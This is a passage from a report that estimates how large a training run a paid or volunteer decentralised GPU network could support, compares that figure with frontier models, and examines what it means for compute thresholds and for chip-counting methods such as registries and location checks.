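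Generating answers also makes up a large share of the work. INTELLECT-2 increased that share by discarding groups of answers that were all equally good or bad, since the model can't learn from comparing them.

Downloads are still a problem for large models. INTELLECT-2's 32 billion parameters take 64 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for any gaming card without compression or splitting. Downloading them takes about 27 minutes at the median US speed and more than four hours at the global median of 33.9 Mbps reported by ISPreview. The method also needs an existing model to improve and a cluster that can train it, so it doesn't remove the need for ordinary training.

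Memory bandwidth limits how fast a card generates text, so FLOP/s is a poor measure of how much text generation a network can contribute. The efficiency ranges below therefore apply only to training a model from scratch.

### Efficiency ranges

The table multiplies utilisation by training efficiency to give the share of peak 16-bit speed that becomes effective compute.

| | Low | Central | High | Evidence |
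|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About 100 data-centre nodes** | | | | |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% | Measured in, or calculated from, real runs |
| Training efficiency | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Converted from measurements on small models |
| Combined | 2% | 14% | 26% | |
| **10,000 data-centre nodes** | | | | |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% | Assumed to stay the same |
| Training efficiency | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.37 | Extrapolated |
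| Combined | 1% | 5% | 15% | |
| **10,000 single consumer cards** | | | | |
| Utilisation | 5% | 15% | 22% | High value calculated from Pluralis-8B, others estimated |
| Training efficiency | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Extrapolated |
| Combined | 0.3% | 3% | 10% | |

For data-centre nodes, the high utilisation value is close to what Jaghouar and colleagues measured while INTELLECT-1 was running. The low value is what Covenant-72B reached, judging by its published settings. INTELLECT-1's utilisation also falls to about 20% if its 17 days of interruptions and data exchange are counted.

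The training efficiencies for about 100 nodes come from the AdamW and SPlus results at 96 nodes. The central value uses the stricter comparison for SPlus. For 10,000 data-centre nodes, the central value uses Epoch AI's sixfold cut, and the high value assumes that each eightfold increase in nodes reduces efficiency by a factor of only 1.25. The low value is a judgement that allows for efficiency losses continuing to accelerate as nodes are added.

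For consumer cards, the central utilisation is 15%, which is 30% halved to account for the slowdown that Long reports. The low utilisation is roughly what the RTX 4090 in the earlier example would reach on a 20 Mbps connection with 100 steps between exchanges and no compression. The high training efficiency assumes that groups of cards can share a model as effectively as a data-centre node can hold one. The low training efficiency is for cards that each hold a whole model, and it does not account for that model being too small.

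These percentages apply only to dense 16-bit speeds with 32-bit accumulation. The same amount of useful training would be half the percentage for an H100, and a quarter for an RTX 4090, if measured against their advertised 8-bit speeds.

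## How large a training run could the pool support?

A network that paid its contributors could probably do about 2.6e25 FLOP of effective training in 100 days, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4. Small and medium clusters would supply almost four-fifths of that, and consumer GPUs the rest. The true figure could plausibly be four times lower or ten times higher. Volunteers' gaming cards alone would provide only about 3e22 FLOP.

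### Consumer GPUs

Most of the inputs are the ranges from the preceding sections, but the formula also needs the share of computing power on cards with enough memory to train a large model. The central pool of 87,000 H100e for paid owners includes every working card, and many have too little. The central value for this share is about 25%, which is the portion of consumer computing power on cards with at least 16 GB, enough for one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. The low value, 6%, is in the middle of the range for 24 GB cards, which Pluralis-8B required. The high value assumes that developers find a method that works on any card.

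| Factor (paid owners) | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock (H100e) | 7.7 million | 12.4 million | 18.4 million | 2.4 |
| Share in cards with enough memory | 6% | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| Participation rate | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 50 |
| Availability | 40% | 70% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Utilisation | 5% | 15% | 22% | 4.4 |
| Training efficiency | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 9 |

The central case works out as follows:

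| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usable pool | 12.4 million × 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.7 | 21,700 H100e |
| Peak speed | × 9.89e14 FLOP/s | 2.1e19 FLOP/s |
| Delivered training compute | × 0.15 × 8.64 million seconds | 2.8e25 FLOP |
| Effective compute | × 0.2 | 5.6e24 FLOP |

About 250,000 cards would be online at a time. If each card were a separate node, Epoch AI's trend would put training efficiency at about 0.09, so the central value of 0.2 assumes that groups of cards share each copy of the model. A run of 2.8e25 FLOP suits a model with about 480 billion parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. One copy would fill about 480 cards with 16 GB each, so the groups would have to be large. Nobody has trained a model this way, and Pluralis-8B split its model into only seven parts.

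For volunteers, the low, central and high values are 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.1% for participation, and 20%, 40% and 65% for availability. In the central case, the usable pool is only 124 H100e, which would deliver 1.6e23 FLOP, or 3.2e22 FLOP of effective compute.

### Small and medium clusters

For clusters, availability means the share of computing power that is idle, and participation means the share of that idle power that owners rent to the network. The central values, a fifth and a tenth, come from the earlier scenario. The low and high values for participation are guesses, because no project has recorded how many cluster owners would join.

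| Factor | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock (H100e) | 1 million | 1.6 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 |
| Availability | 10% | 20% | 40% | 4 |
| Participation rate | 2% | 10% | 50% | 25 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2 |
| Training efficiency | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 13 |

The central pool of 32,000 H100e would deliver 8.2e25 FLOP in 100 days, or 2.1e25 FLOP of effective compute. If it were made up of servers with eight B200s each, like those used for Covenant-72B, it would have about 1,600 nodes. Epoch AI's trend gives an efficiency of 0.24 for that many nodes.

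Clusters could therefore support a training run almost four times as large as gaming cards could, although the usable pools differ by only half. Most of the difference comes from utilisation, which is twice as high for machines with fast internal connections. The estimate is also conservative because the stock figure is for the end of 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown quickly since.

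### Why the low and high values should not be multiplied together

Multiplying all the low values for paid gaming cards gives 4.0e21 effective FLOP, and multiplying all the high values gives 7.4e26, almost 190,000 times as much. Neither result is realistic. If each of the six factors independently had a 5% chance of being at or below its low value, the chance of all six being that low would be about 1 in 64 million. For volunteers, the low values give a network with half the computing power of one H100.

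Combining the extremes of every factor exaggerates the range even when the factors are few and well known. Epoch AI estimates how much electrical power OpenAI's computers used at the end of 2025. It starts from a disclosed 1,900 megawatts and adjusts for rounding, for what OpenAI meant by "power" and for possible errors in the disclosure. The low ends of the three adjustments together give about 1,230 megawatts, and the high ends give 2,440. Epoch AI's own 90% range is narrower, at 1,441 to 2,291.

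Epoch AI gets that range by random sampling (the Monte Carlo method). A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, covering 90% of the results. High draws for some factors usually offset low draws for others, so extreme results are rare.

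When the factors are simply multiplied, a formula gives the same answer as a very large number of draws. It assumes lognormal distributions, in which a factor is as likely to be at least twice its central value as to be at most half of it. For each factor, let r be the square root of high ÷ low. The spread of the result, R, is then:

(ln R)² = the sum of (ln r)² over all the factors

The 90% range runs from the central estimate divided by R to the central estimate multiplied by R. R is 17 for paid gaming cards and 9.5 for clusters. The table compares these ranges with the results of multiplying together all the low values or all the high values.

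| Result (FLOP) | All low | 5th percentile | Central | 95th percentile | All high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' GPUs, delivered | 2.0e20 | 6.6e21 | 1.6e23 | 3.8e24 | 2.2e25 |
| Volunteers' GPUs, effective | 9.9e18 | 1.1e21 | 3.2e22 | 9.2e23 | 1.0e25 |
| Paid GPUs, delivered | 7.9e22 | 2.1e24 | 2.8e25 | 3.7e26 | 1.6e27 |
| Paid GPUs, effective | 4.0e21 | 3.3e23 | 5.6e24 | 9.3e25 | 7.4e26 |
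| Clusters, delivered | 3.4e24 | 1.3e25 | 8.2e25 | 5.2e26 | 1.7e27 |
| Clusters, effective | 1.7e23 | 2.2e24 | 2.1e25 | 1.9e26 | 1.1e27 |

The central values for paid GPUs and clusters add up to 2.6e25 effective FLOP, with a 90% range of roughly 6e24 to 3e26. The median of the sum would be higher, near 4e25, because an unusually high value for either source raises the sum more than an unusually low one reduces it. Adding the two assumes that one run could use both kinds of hardware without further losses. Using only the clusters would be simpler to organise and would reduce the total by only about a fifth.

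These percentiles are only as reliable as the ranges behind them, several of which are judgements. Epoch AI (2026) likewise says its own models involve "some guesswork". The formula also gives factors such as availability a small chance of exceeding 100%. Capping them in a computer simulation would slightly lower the top of the range.

A bigger simplification is treating the factors as independent. Better pay would probably raise both participation and availability, which widens the range. A larger network trains less efficiently, which narrows it. On Epoch AI's trend, raising participation from 1% to 5% would multiply effective compute by about 3.7, not 5. A simulation can allow for such links, as when Epoch AI samples Anthropic's computing bills for 2024 and 2025 with a correlation of 0.5 because an error in one probably affects the other.

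### What moves the answer most

Participation has the largest effect. For paid gaming cards, it accounts for 48% of the uncertainty, measured by each factor's share of (ln R)². Memory accounts for 25%, training efficiency for 15% and utilisation for 7%. The installed stock and availability account for about 2% each.

Changing one factor at a time gives the same result. With the other factors at their central values, raising participation from its low to its high value increases effective compute from 5.6e23 to 2.8e25 FLOP. Raising the stock from its low to its high value increases effective compute only from 3.5e24 to 8.3e24 FLOP. A perfect count of the world's graphics cards would therefore barely narrow the estimate.

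For clusters, participation accounts for 51% of the uncertainty and training efficiency for 33%. The evidence on training efficiency is still changing, and some of it is discouraging. *LACCO* (2026) tested DiLoCo and several variants that exchange data while computing, using a model with 134 million parameters. DiLoCo's loss rose by 0.7% when the number of nodes went from 2 to 4, by 2.3% from 4 to 8 and by 3.8% from 8 to 16. By the conversion used earlier, the last doubling is equivalent to halving training compute, whereas Epoch AI's trend implies a reduction of about an eighth. *LACCO* used a very small model and did not retune its settings for each number of nodes, so the result probably overstates the problem for large models.

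The organisers would choose the length of the run rather than estimate it. A 200-day run would deliver twice as much computation as a 100-day run if the pool stayed the same size. Epoch AI finds that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A decentralised project would have more trouble extending its run because it would have to keep replacing members who leave.

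### Checking Epoch AI's projection

In the best-known projection, published in December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that a pool the size of Folding@home could support a training run of about 2e25 FLOP, and that a pool built with as much capital as Bitcoin has attracted could support one of 3e27 FLOP. It concludes that decentralised runs are growing much faster than frontier runs but are unlikely to catch up this decade. That conclusion holds up, although several of the figures are inconsistent with each other.

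The figure of 2e25 FLOP for the Folding@home run assumes that the hardware runs at its peak speed. Figures in *GPT@home*, an article by Gensyn, a start-up building a decentralised training network, show how much this matters. GPT-4's 20,000 A100s had a peak speed of 6.28e18 FLOP/s, and OpenAI used 32 to 36% of it. At 34%, those GPUs would need 114 days to perform GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP. At the same utilisation, a pool with Folding@home's peak speed of 2.43e18 FLOP/s would need 294 days.

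Newer hardware could raise the figure. With today's average gaming GPUs, a pool of the same size would deliver 2.1e25 FLOP in 100 days at 23% utilisation, close to the rate Pluralis-8B achieved. But if only a quarter of that computing power is in cards with enough memory, and training efficiency is 0.2, the effective total is about 1e24 FLOP.

The figure of 3e27 FLOP for the Bitcoin run is the output of 600,000 H100e over 100 days at 30% of their 8-bit peak. It describes a single gigawatt data centre, so it leaves out the losses of decentralised training. At 16 bits, and with the sixfold loss that Epoch AI gives for 10,000 nodes, the same hardware would produce about 2.6e26 effective FLOP. The two ends of the projection therefore rest on different assumptions about precision and utilisation.

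Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs are growing 20x a year and frontier runs 5x, so the gap between them shrinks fourfold each year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4, or 5.0 years. The article gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. The actual ratio between Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP, and Consilience, at 2.9e23, is close to that, at about 1,700, so "1,000" may be rounded.

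The 20x rate may be rounded too. Epoch AI derives it from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. That is 14x a year over five full years, and at that rate a 1,000-fold gap would take 6.6 years to close.

Epoch AI says that decentralised training runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present size, and that this could take 3 to 6 years at the current rate. But the runs are growing 20x a year, and at that rate it would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years. The published range almost exactly matches growth of 4x a year, which suggests that Epoch AI used the rate at which the gap with the frontier is closing instead of the rate at which the runs are growing. The longer range would be right if the limit itself rose 5x a year, as it might if contributors' hardware improved and multiplied as fast as the frontier's, but Epoch AI does not make that assumption.

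Epoch AI gives 9e17 FLOP/s as the speed of Templar, the largest network it found. Folding@home's peak is only 2.7 times that, and a gigawatt data centre's 3e20 FLOP/s is about 330 times. These figures would allow growth of about 3 to 300 times, but Epoch AI's article gives a range of 30 to 3,000. A starting speed of about 1e17 FLOP/s would explain that range. Epoch AI may have started from a slower network than Templar, since the example cited in that passage is Prime Intellect's network. With the 6.8e16 FLOP/s calculated earlier from Lidin and colleagues' settings as the starting speed, the range would be 36 to 4,400 times.

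Correcting the growth period makes catching up look less likely. If there is room for 50-fold growth, decentralised runs growing 20x a year would reach that limit in 1.3 years. Frontier runs would grow eightfold in that time, so a 1,000-fold gap would shrink to about 160-fold. If there is room for 5,000-fold growth, the gap would shrink to about 19-fold after 2.8 years. In both cases, the networks would run out of hardware to recruit before they caught up, and could then grow only as fast as the stock of hardware and their share of it.

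The 20x rate may already have ended. INTELLECT-1 used 6e22 FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used 4.8e23 by March 2026. Compute therefore grew eightfold in about 16 months, or 4.8x a year, roughly as fast as frontier runs have grown. Pluralis-8B, which finished three months later, used a fifteenth as much. Three runs are too few to establish a trend, but much of the earlier growth came from starting with tiny models.

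### How far behind the frontier would it be?

Published estimates of frontier training compute are now old. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP contains no closed models from 2026, and in July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8e23 | From parameters and tokens |
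| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | Low precision |
| Paid pool, central case | 2.6e25 effective | Calculated above |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8e25 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | Approximate |

A pool of the central estimated size could therefore train a model of roughly GPT-4's scale, with about a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute. The top of the 90% range, 3e26 FLOP, is also below Grok 4's total. Epoch AI infers some of its other estimates from models' test scores, which gives results that are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but an error of that size would not close the twentyfold gap between the central estimate and Grok 4.

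The current gap is probably much larger. If training compute has kept growing at 4 to 6x a year since Grok 4, which is Epoch AI's 90% range for the trend, the largest run in autumn 2026 would be around 3e27 to 5e27 FLOP, more than 100 times the central estimate. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) noted that developers often keep such figures secret. In September 2025, it asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. On a 5x trend, someone would have passed 1e27 FLOP around the end of 2025.

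Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had total computing power of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The central pool, at about 54,000 H100e, is 3% of that, though OpenAI also needs its chips for research and for running its products.

One donor's well-connected cluster can outperform thousands of volunteers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open training run on computing power donated by Jensen Huang's family foundation. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5e24 FLOP. That is five times Covenant-72B's training compute and almost 16 times what the central volunteer pool would deliver. To finish by 1 December, as planned, the run would need only about 1,100 H100e at 30% utilisation.

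### Projections to 2028 and 2030

The capacity of future pools depends on how fast the hardware stock and participation grow and how fast training methods improve. The table gives three sets of assumptions, none of which is a forecast.

| Growth per year | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer GPU stock | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Small and medium cluster stock | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Participation | None | 20% | 50% |
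| Utilisation × training efficiency | None | 15% | 35% |

In the fast case, participation and efficiency reach the high values from the earlier tables by 2030. The frontier figures start from Grok 4 and grow 4.6x a year, the median assumption in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Autumn of | Slow | Central | Fast | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.6e25 | 2.6e25 | 2.6e25 | 3.4e27 |
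| 2028 | 3.6e25 | 1.0e26 | 3.7e26 | 7.1e28 |
| 2030 | 4.9e25 | 4.1e26 | 5.7e27 | 1.5e30 |

In the central case, the pool could support a training run the size of Grok 4's shortly after 2030, about five years after xAI trained that model. By then, frontier runs would be thousands of times larger. To match the frontier by 2030, the pool would have to grow more than 15-fold every year, compared with just under fourfold in the fast case.

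Growth in frontier training runs might also slow. Gensyn expects runs of about 2e29 FLOP by 2030, still 35 times what the pool could support in the fast case. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, about what Bitcoin's miners have spent in total. By Epoch AI's conversion, such a cluster could train a model with 3e27 FLOP at 2025 prices, and with more as chips get cheaper. The pool would therefore match the frontier by 2030 only if frontier growth stalled and the pool came close to its fast case.

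### Could networks grow faster than this?

The strongest arguments that a pool could support very large training runs come from companies that would profit from it. Long, writing for Pluralis Research in 2024, argues that a single protocol, Bitcoin, has already assembled far more hardware than any central owner. Bitcoin mining used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy in 2024 would draw 240 megawatts. He expects that an AI network that attracted contributors on that scale could train models several orders of magnitude larger than anyone else could.

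Comparing electricity use greatly exaggerates what such a network could train. Mining hardware is cheap for the power it draws, so the same money spent on AI data centres would buy only about a seventeenth as many gigawatts.

Gensyn makes a similar argument from Ethereum, which it says used 70 terawatt-hours a year across several million GPUs. That is an average of 8 gigawatts, or a kilowatt per GPU if there were 8 million of them. An RTX 4090 draws less than half that, so either the energy figure is too high or the number of GPUs is too low. But even the lower estimates of Ethereum's size support Gensyn's main point, that a network can pay early contributors in tokens that rise in value as it grows, and so recruit hardware before it has a product to sell. Gensyn acknowledges that a network could end up paying for hardware that nobody wants to use, and that mining and training have different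 requirements.

Long adds that a network could be useful before it trains a frontier model. It could start by adapting existing open models to narrow purposes, then use the income or interest this attracts to recruit members for larger runs. He also expects lower costs, because scattered machines need no central cooling and can use cheap electricity from sources too small for a data centre.

In principle, a pool could recruit plenty of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's share to keep growing in 2026. That would leave less computing power for others and probably raise its price.

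### Why they might grow more slowly

Cost is the main obstacle. At the $2.60 an hour used earlier, renting the central pool of 32,000 H100e from cluster owners for 100 days would cost about $200 million. Because training efficiency is only 0.25, a customer could train an equally good model on one well-connected cluster for about $50 million, assuming the same rent and utilisation. Gaming cards would be even worse value. At half the H100's hourly rate, training a model on them would cost about $68 million, compared with $14 million on a single cluster.

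Long replies that price matters less than quality, since the best model wins most of the market. That could justify an expensive decentralised run if it produced the best model, but not one that produces a GPT-4-sized model years later. Participants in that run would need another reason to accept the extra cost, such as owning part of the model, avoiding a central provider or expecting the network's tokens to rise in value.

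Using the two central pools together for a single run would cost about $270 million, almost twice the $145 million in venture capital for the start-ups that Kryś and colleagues counted in 2025. Token payments could cover the difference, but only while buyers think the tokens are worth something.

A large network may not use all its hardware to train one model. After the first Consilience run, *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced that Nous Research's network would train several models in parallel, because the company had shown that large runs were possible and now wanted better results. If the central paid pool were split into ten equal runs, each would get about 2.6e24 effective FLOP, or somewhat more because each would have fewer nodes.

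Better methods will not necessarily narrow the gap either. Kryś and colleagues point out that the largest companies can quickly adopt any technique that helps decentralised networks. The start-ups have already missed one ambitious target of training models as capable as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. In *ImportAI 449* (March 2026), Clark described Covenant-72B as the kind of model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

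## What would the estimate change for regulators, and how could they improve it?

Regulators could use an estimate of the pool to judge which legal thresholds a network could reach without a large data centre. On the central estimate, a network that paid its contributors would easily exceed the EU's threshold for the most powerful models and narrowly exceed California's and New York's. Official counts of hardware could make the estimate more reliable, but most of the proposed counting methods cover only data-centre chips. Nor would counting hardware show how many owners would join, which is the biggest unknown.

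### Which thresholds could a network reach?

The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The model's provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on the developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations.

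The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much lower limits. It is a non-profit that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its draft treaty, set out by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has three main limits:

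- States would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP.
- Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster above 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility and on a register that states update every 90 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of those four, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training above 1e27 FLOP and require a licence above 1e25 FLOP.

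These thresholds count operations, so they should be compared with delivered training compute. The table shows which pools could reach each threshold in 100 days. "Low" and "high" are the ends of the 90% ranges in the previous section.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect | Volunteers' gaming cards | Paid gaming cards | Small and medium clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 1e22 | Approval and monitoring | Central and high | All | All |
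| MIRI's draft treaty | 1e24 | Ban | High only | All | All |
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | Extra duties for systemic risk | None | Central and high | All |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 1e26 | Duties on developers | None | High only | High only |
| Miotti and Aguirre | 1e27 | Ban | None | None | None |

Under the central estimates, paid gaming cards and clusters would together deliver 1.1e26 FLOP, just above the two US states' threshold of 1e26. This small margin means little because the total also depends on how long the run lasts. The clusters alone would pass the threshold after 122 days, and they have a little over a 40% chance of passing it within 100 days.

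The pools' effective compute would be only about 2.6e25 FLOP, but the law would treat the resulting model like one trained with four times as much.

No decentralised run has come close to the thresholds in force. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute set by the EU's threshold. But INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B each used between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, so they would have needed approval under MIRI's draft.

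Some proposals also limit speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would ban anything above 1e19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would ban anything above 1e20 FLOP/s. The two central pools have a combined peak of about 5e19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, between the two limits. At 8 bits, their peak would be about 1.5e20 FLOP/s, above both. A speed limit therefore has to specify a precision, because the same network could be under the limit at 16 bits and over it at 8 bits.

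### Who would be responsible for a shared run?

The EU's duties fall on a model's provider. A company that organises a training run and releases the model fits that description far better than someone who lent a graphics card. The best-known runs so far have had such a company. For example, Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, and Pluralis Research decided which machines could join Pluralis-8B.

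A run without an organiser would be harder to regulate. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer network would have no one who was obviously accountable. Regulators could try to hold responsible whoever wrote the software, started the run or published the model, but these might be different people in different countries.

Applying a threshold to each contributor would not work. In the central case for paid gaming cards, about 250,000 cards would together perform 2.8e25 FLOP, or about 1.1e20 each. That is roughly a ninetieth of the amount at which MIRI's monitoring would begin.

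MIRI's draft instead makes each state responsible for preventing everyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding the limits. For a run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, US and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval while physically present at the training facility, but a network of home computers has no such facility. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Read literally, it would have prohibited the Pluralis-8B network, which had about 40 H100e spread over many undeclared places.

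### How worried should regulators be?

Epoch AI argues that decentralised projects limit which models regulation can reach, if enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres. Regulators can use the estimate to quantify that limit. They could rely on watching large data centres to enforce a rule for models above 1e27 FLOP, because even the high estimates of delivered compute for paid gaming cards and clusters are only 3.7e26 and 5.2e26 FLOP. They could not rely on this for a rule that starts at 1e25 FLOP. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 1e26 FLOP, which would bring it close to the central estimates for the paid pools.

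Kryś and colleagues are less worried. They point out that new training methods change how developers can use computing power but do not reduce the amount they need, so companies and countries with the most chips will keep their advantage. For the same reason, they expect export controls to remain useful. They add that government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays far behind the frontier and people can develop adequate defences against its misuse.

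The central estimate supports the first of those conditions, since the largest training runs in autumn 2026 probably used over 100 times as much computing power as the pool's effective total. It provides no evidence about defences. Kryś and colleagues also recommend asking how much risk a decentralised model would add to that from existing models. At the central estimate, such a model may add little, because anyone can already download Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained with 3.8e25 FLOP.

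MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that nobody knows how much training compute would produce superintelligence, so governments should set limits well below today's largest models. For the same reason, MIRI does not find it reassuring that a model is behind the frontier. The paper estimates that a training run at 1e24 FLOP, the threshold for its proposed ban, would cost about a million dollars.

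Better algorithms strengthen this argument. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, 20 months from now, the central volunteer pool's 1.6e23 FLOP would achieve what takes 1e24 FLOP today. They conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is one reason their treaty would also restrict AI research. They acknowledge that governments currently have no political will for such an agreement.

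Others see decentralisation as protection against concentrated power. Kryś and colleagues describe the hope that cheap, collectively owned models could stop people and countries from becoming economically and politically dependent on a few AI companies. Decentralised training could also use private data, such as conversations or car sensor records, without the owners handing it over. On this view, forcing all large groups of chips into registered facilities would remove a useful check on the leading companies. But a pool the size of the central estimate would be a weak check, because its models would be years behind those companies' models.

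How strict the rules should be therefore depends mostly on questions that regulators cannot answer by counting chips, such as whether a GPT-4-sized model could become dangerous with better algorithms. An estimate of the pool's size is most useful once a government has chosen a threshold and wants to know whether it can enforce that threshold.

### What a wrong estimate would cost

If regulators overestimated the pool, they might try to control household hardware. Multiplying the high values of every factor for paid gaming cards gives 7.4e26 FLOP of effective compute, more than xAI used for Grok 4. A government that relied on this figure might register or monitor gaming cards, of which there are about 330 million worldwide. In the central case, 99% of these cards would never join a network, even if their owners were paid. Monitoring them all would intrude on the privacy of a very large number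 of people to find the small share who contribute.

If regulators underestimated the pool, their rules could miss large runs. A regulator might, for example, treat the Covenant-72B network's average of 340 H100e as an upper limit and so see no need to look for training outside large data centres. At 30% utilisation, that network would deliver about 9e23 FLOP in 100 days, less than a hundredth of what the central paid pools could deliver.

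Small sites are also the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most undeclared facilities above about 10,000 H100e, unless someone deliberately hid them. Smaller facilities need less distinctive cooling equipment. In one test they describe, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones, which drew as little as half a megawatt.

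Small and medium clusters are therefore hard to see from above, and in the central case they would supply about three-quarters of the delivered compute. But they are much easier to register than home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, the power about 100 H100s need. A government unsure about the pool could register clusters first and leave households alone.

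### Six ways to improve the count

| Method | Devices covered | What it would miss | Cost to privacy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales reporting | New chips and cards of any type | Resale, scrapping and use | Low, if companies report only totals | US reporting duties for some exports |
| Chip registry | Data-centre chips | Gaming cards and undeclared chips | Moderate for companies, high if extended to homes | Proposed |
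| Location checks | Recent data-centre chips that are online | Gaming cards, older chips and what a chip is doing | Moderate | Nvidia requires them of some customers, US bill pending |
| Cloud-customer records | Rented data-centre chips | Home cards and chips that owners use themselves | Moderate | US rule in force for certain foreign customers |
| Hardware survey | Any device, including home cards | People who refuse, and hidden clusters | Low, if voluntary and anonymous | No official survey of household GPUs appears to exist |
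| Driver statistics | GPUs in working computers | Stored cards, offline machines and users who opt out | High, unless the maker collects only totals | No duty to publish them appears to exist |

The simplest improvement would be to require manufacturers to publish how many of each model they ship every quarter. They already know these totals, and estimators would no longer have to work backwards from Nvidia's revenue or rely on a market-research firm for graphics card figures.

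Current duties are much narrower. In November 2026, the US introduced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to US-headquartered companies there are exempt but must be reported. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report monthly, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says whoever exports or transfers the chips must report. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

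**A chip registry** would track individual chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term because few factories make advanced chips. Chips that people already own would be harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data link 78% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. The remaining 4.5 million probably include the chips in most small and medium clusters, which a registry would cover only if their owners came forward.

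A registry also needs a fair way to measure a cluster's size. Under MIRI's draft, size is the sum of each chip's Total Processing Performance, the US export-control measure. This measure gives gaming cards twice the weight that their 16-bit speed would. About 48 RTX 4090s would count as a registrable cluster, although it would take 96 to match the 16-bit speed of 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that registration count memory as well as speed.

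In **location checks**, a server in a known place typically contacts the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention, and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

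CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's own tracking tool so far covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, no more than about 1% of the world's AI chips. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool.

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that applies to chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and let it accept periodic audits instead of location signals. A law on those terms would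 not help regulators count chips that stay in the US.

**Cloud-customer records** already show providers which chips each customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected. Ansari rates using these records as possible now. They could show how much capacity small providers leave unrented, which would replace the guess that a fifth is idle. Regulators would not need to see customers' code or data, but they would learn who rents what.

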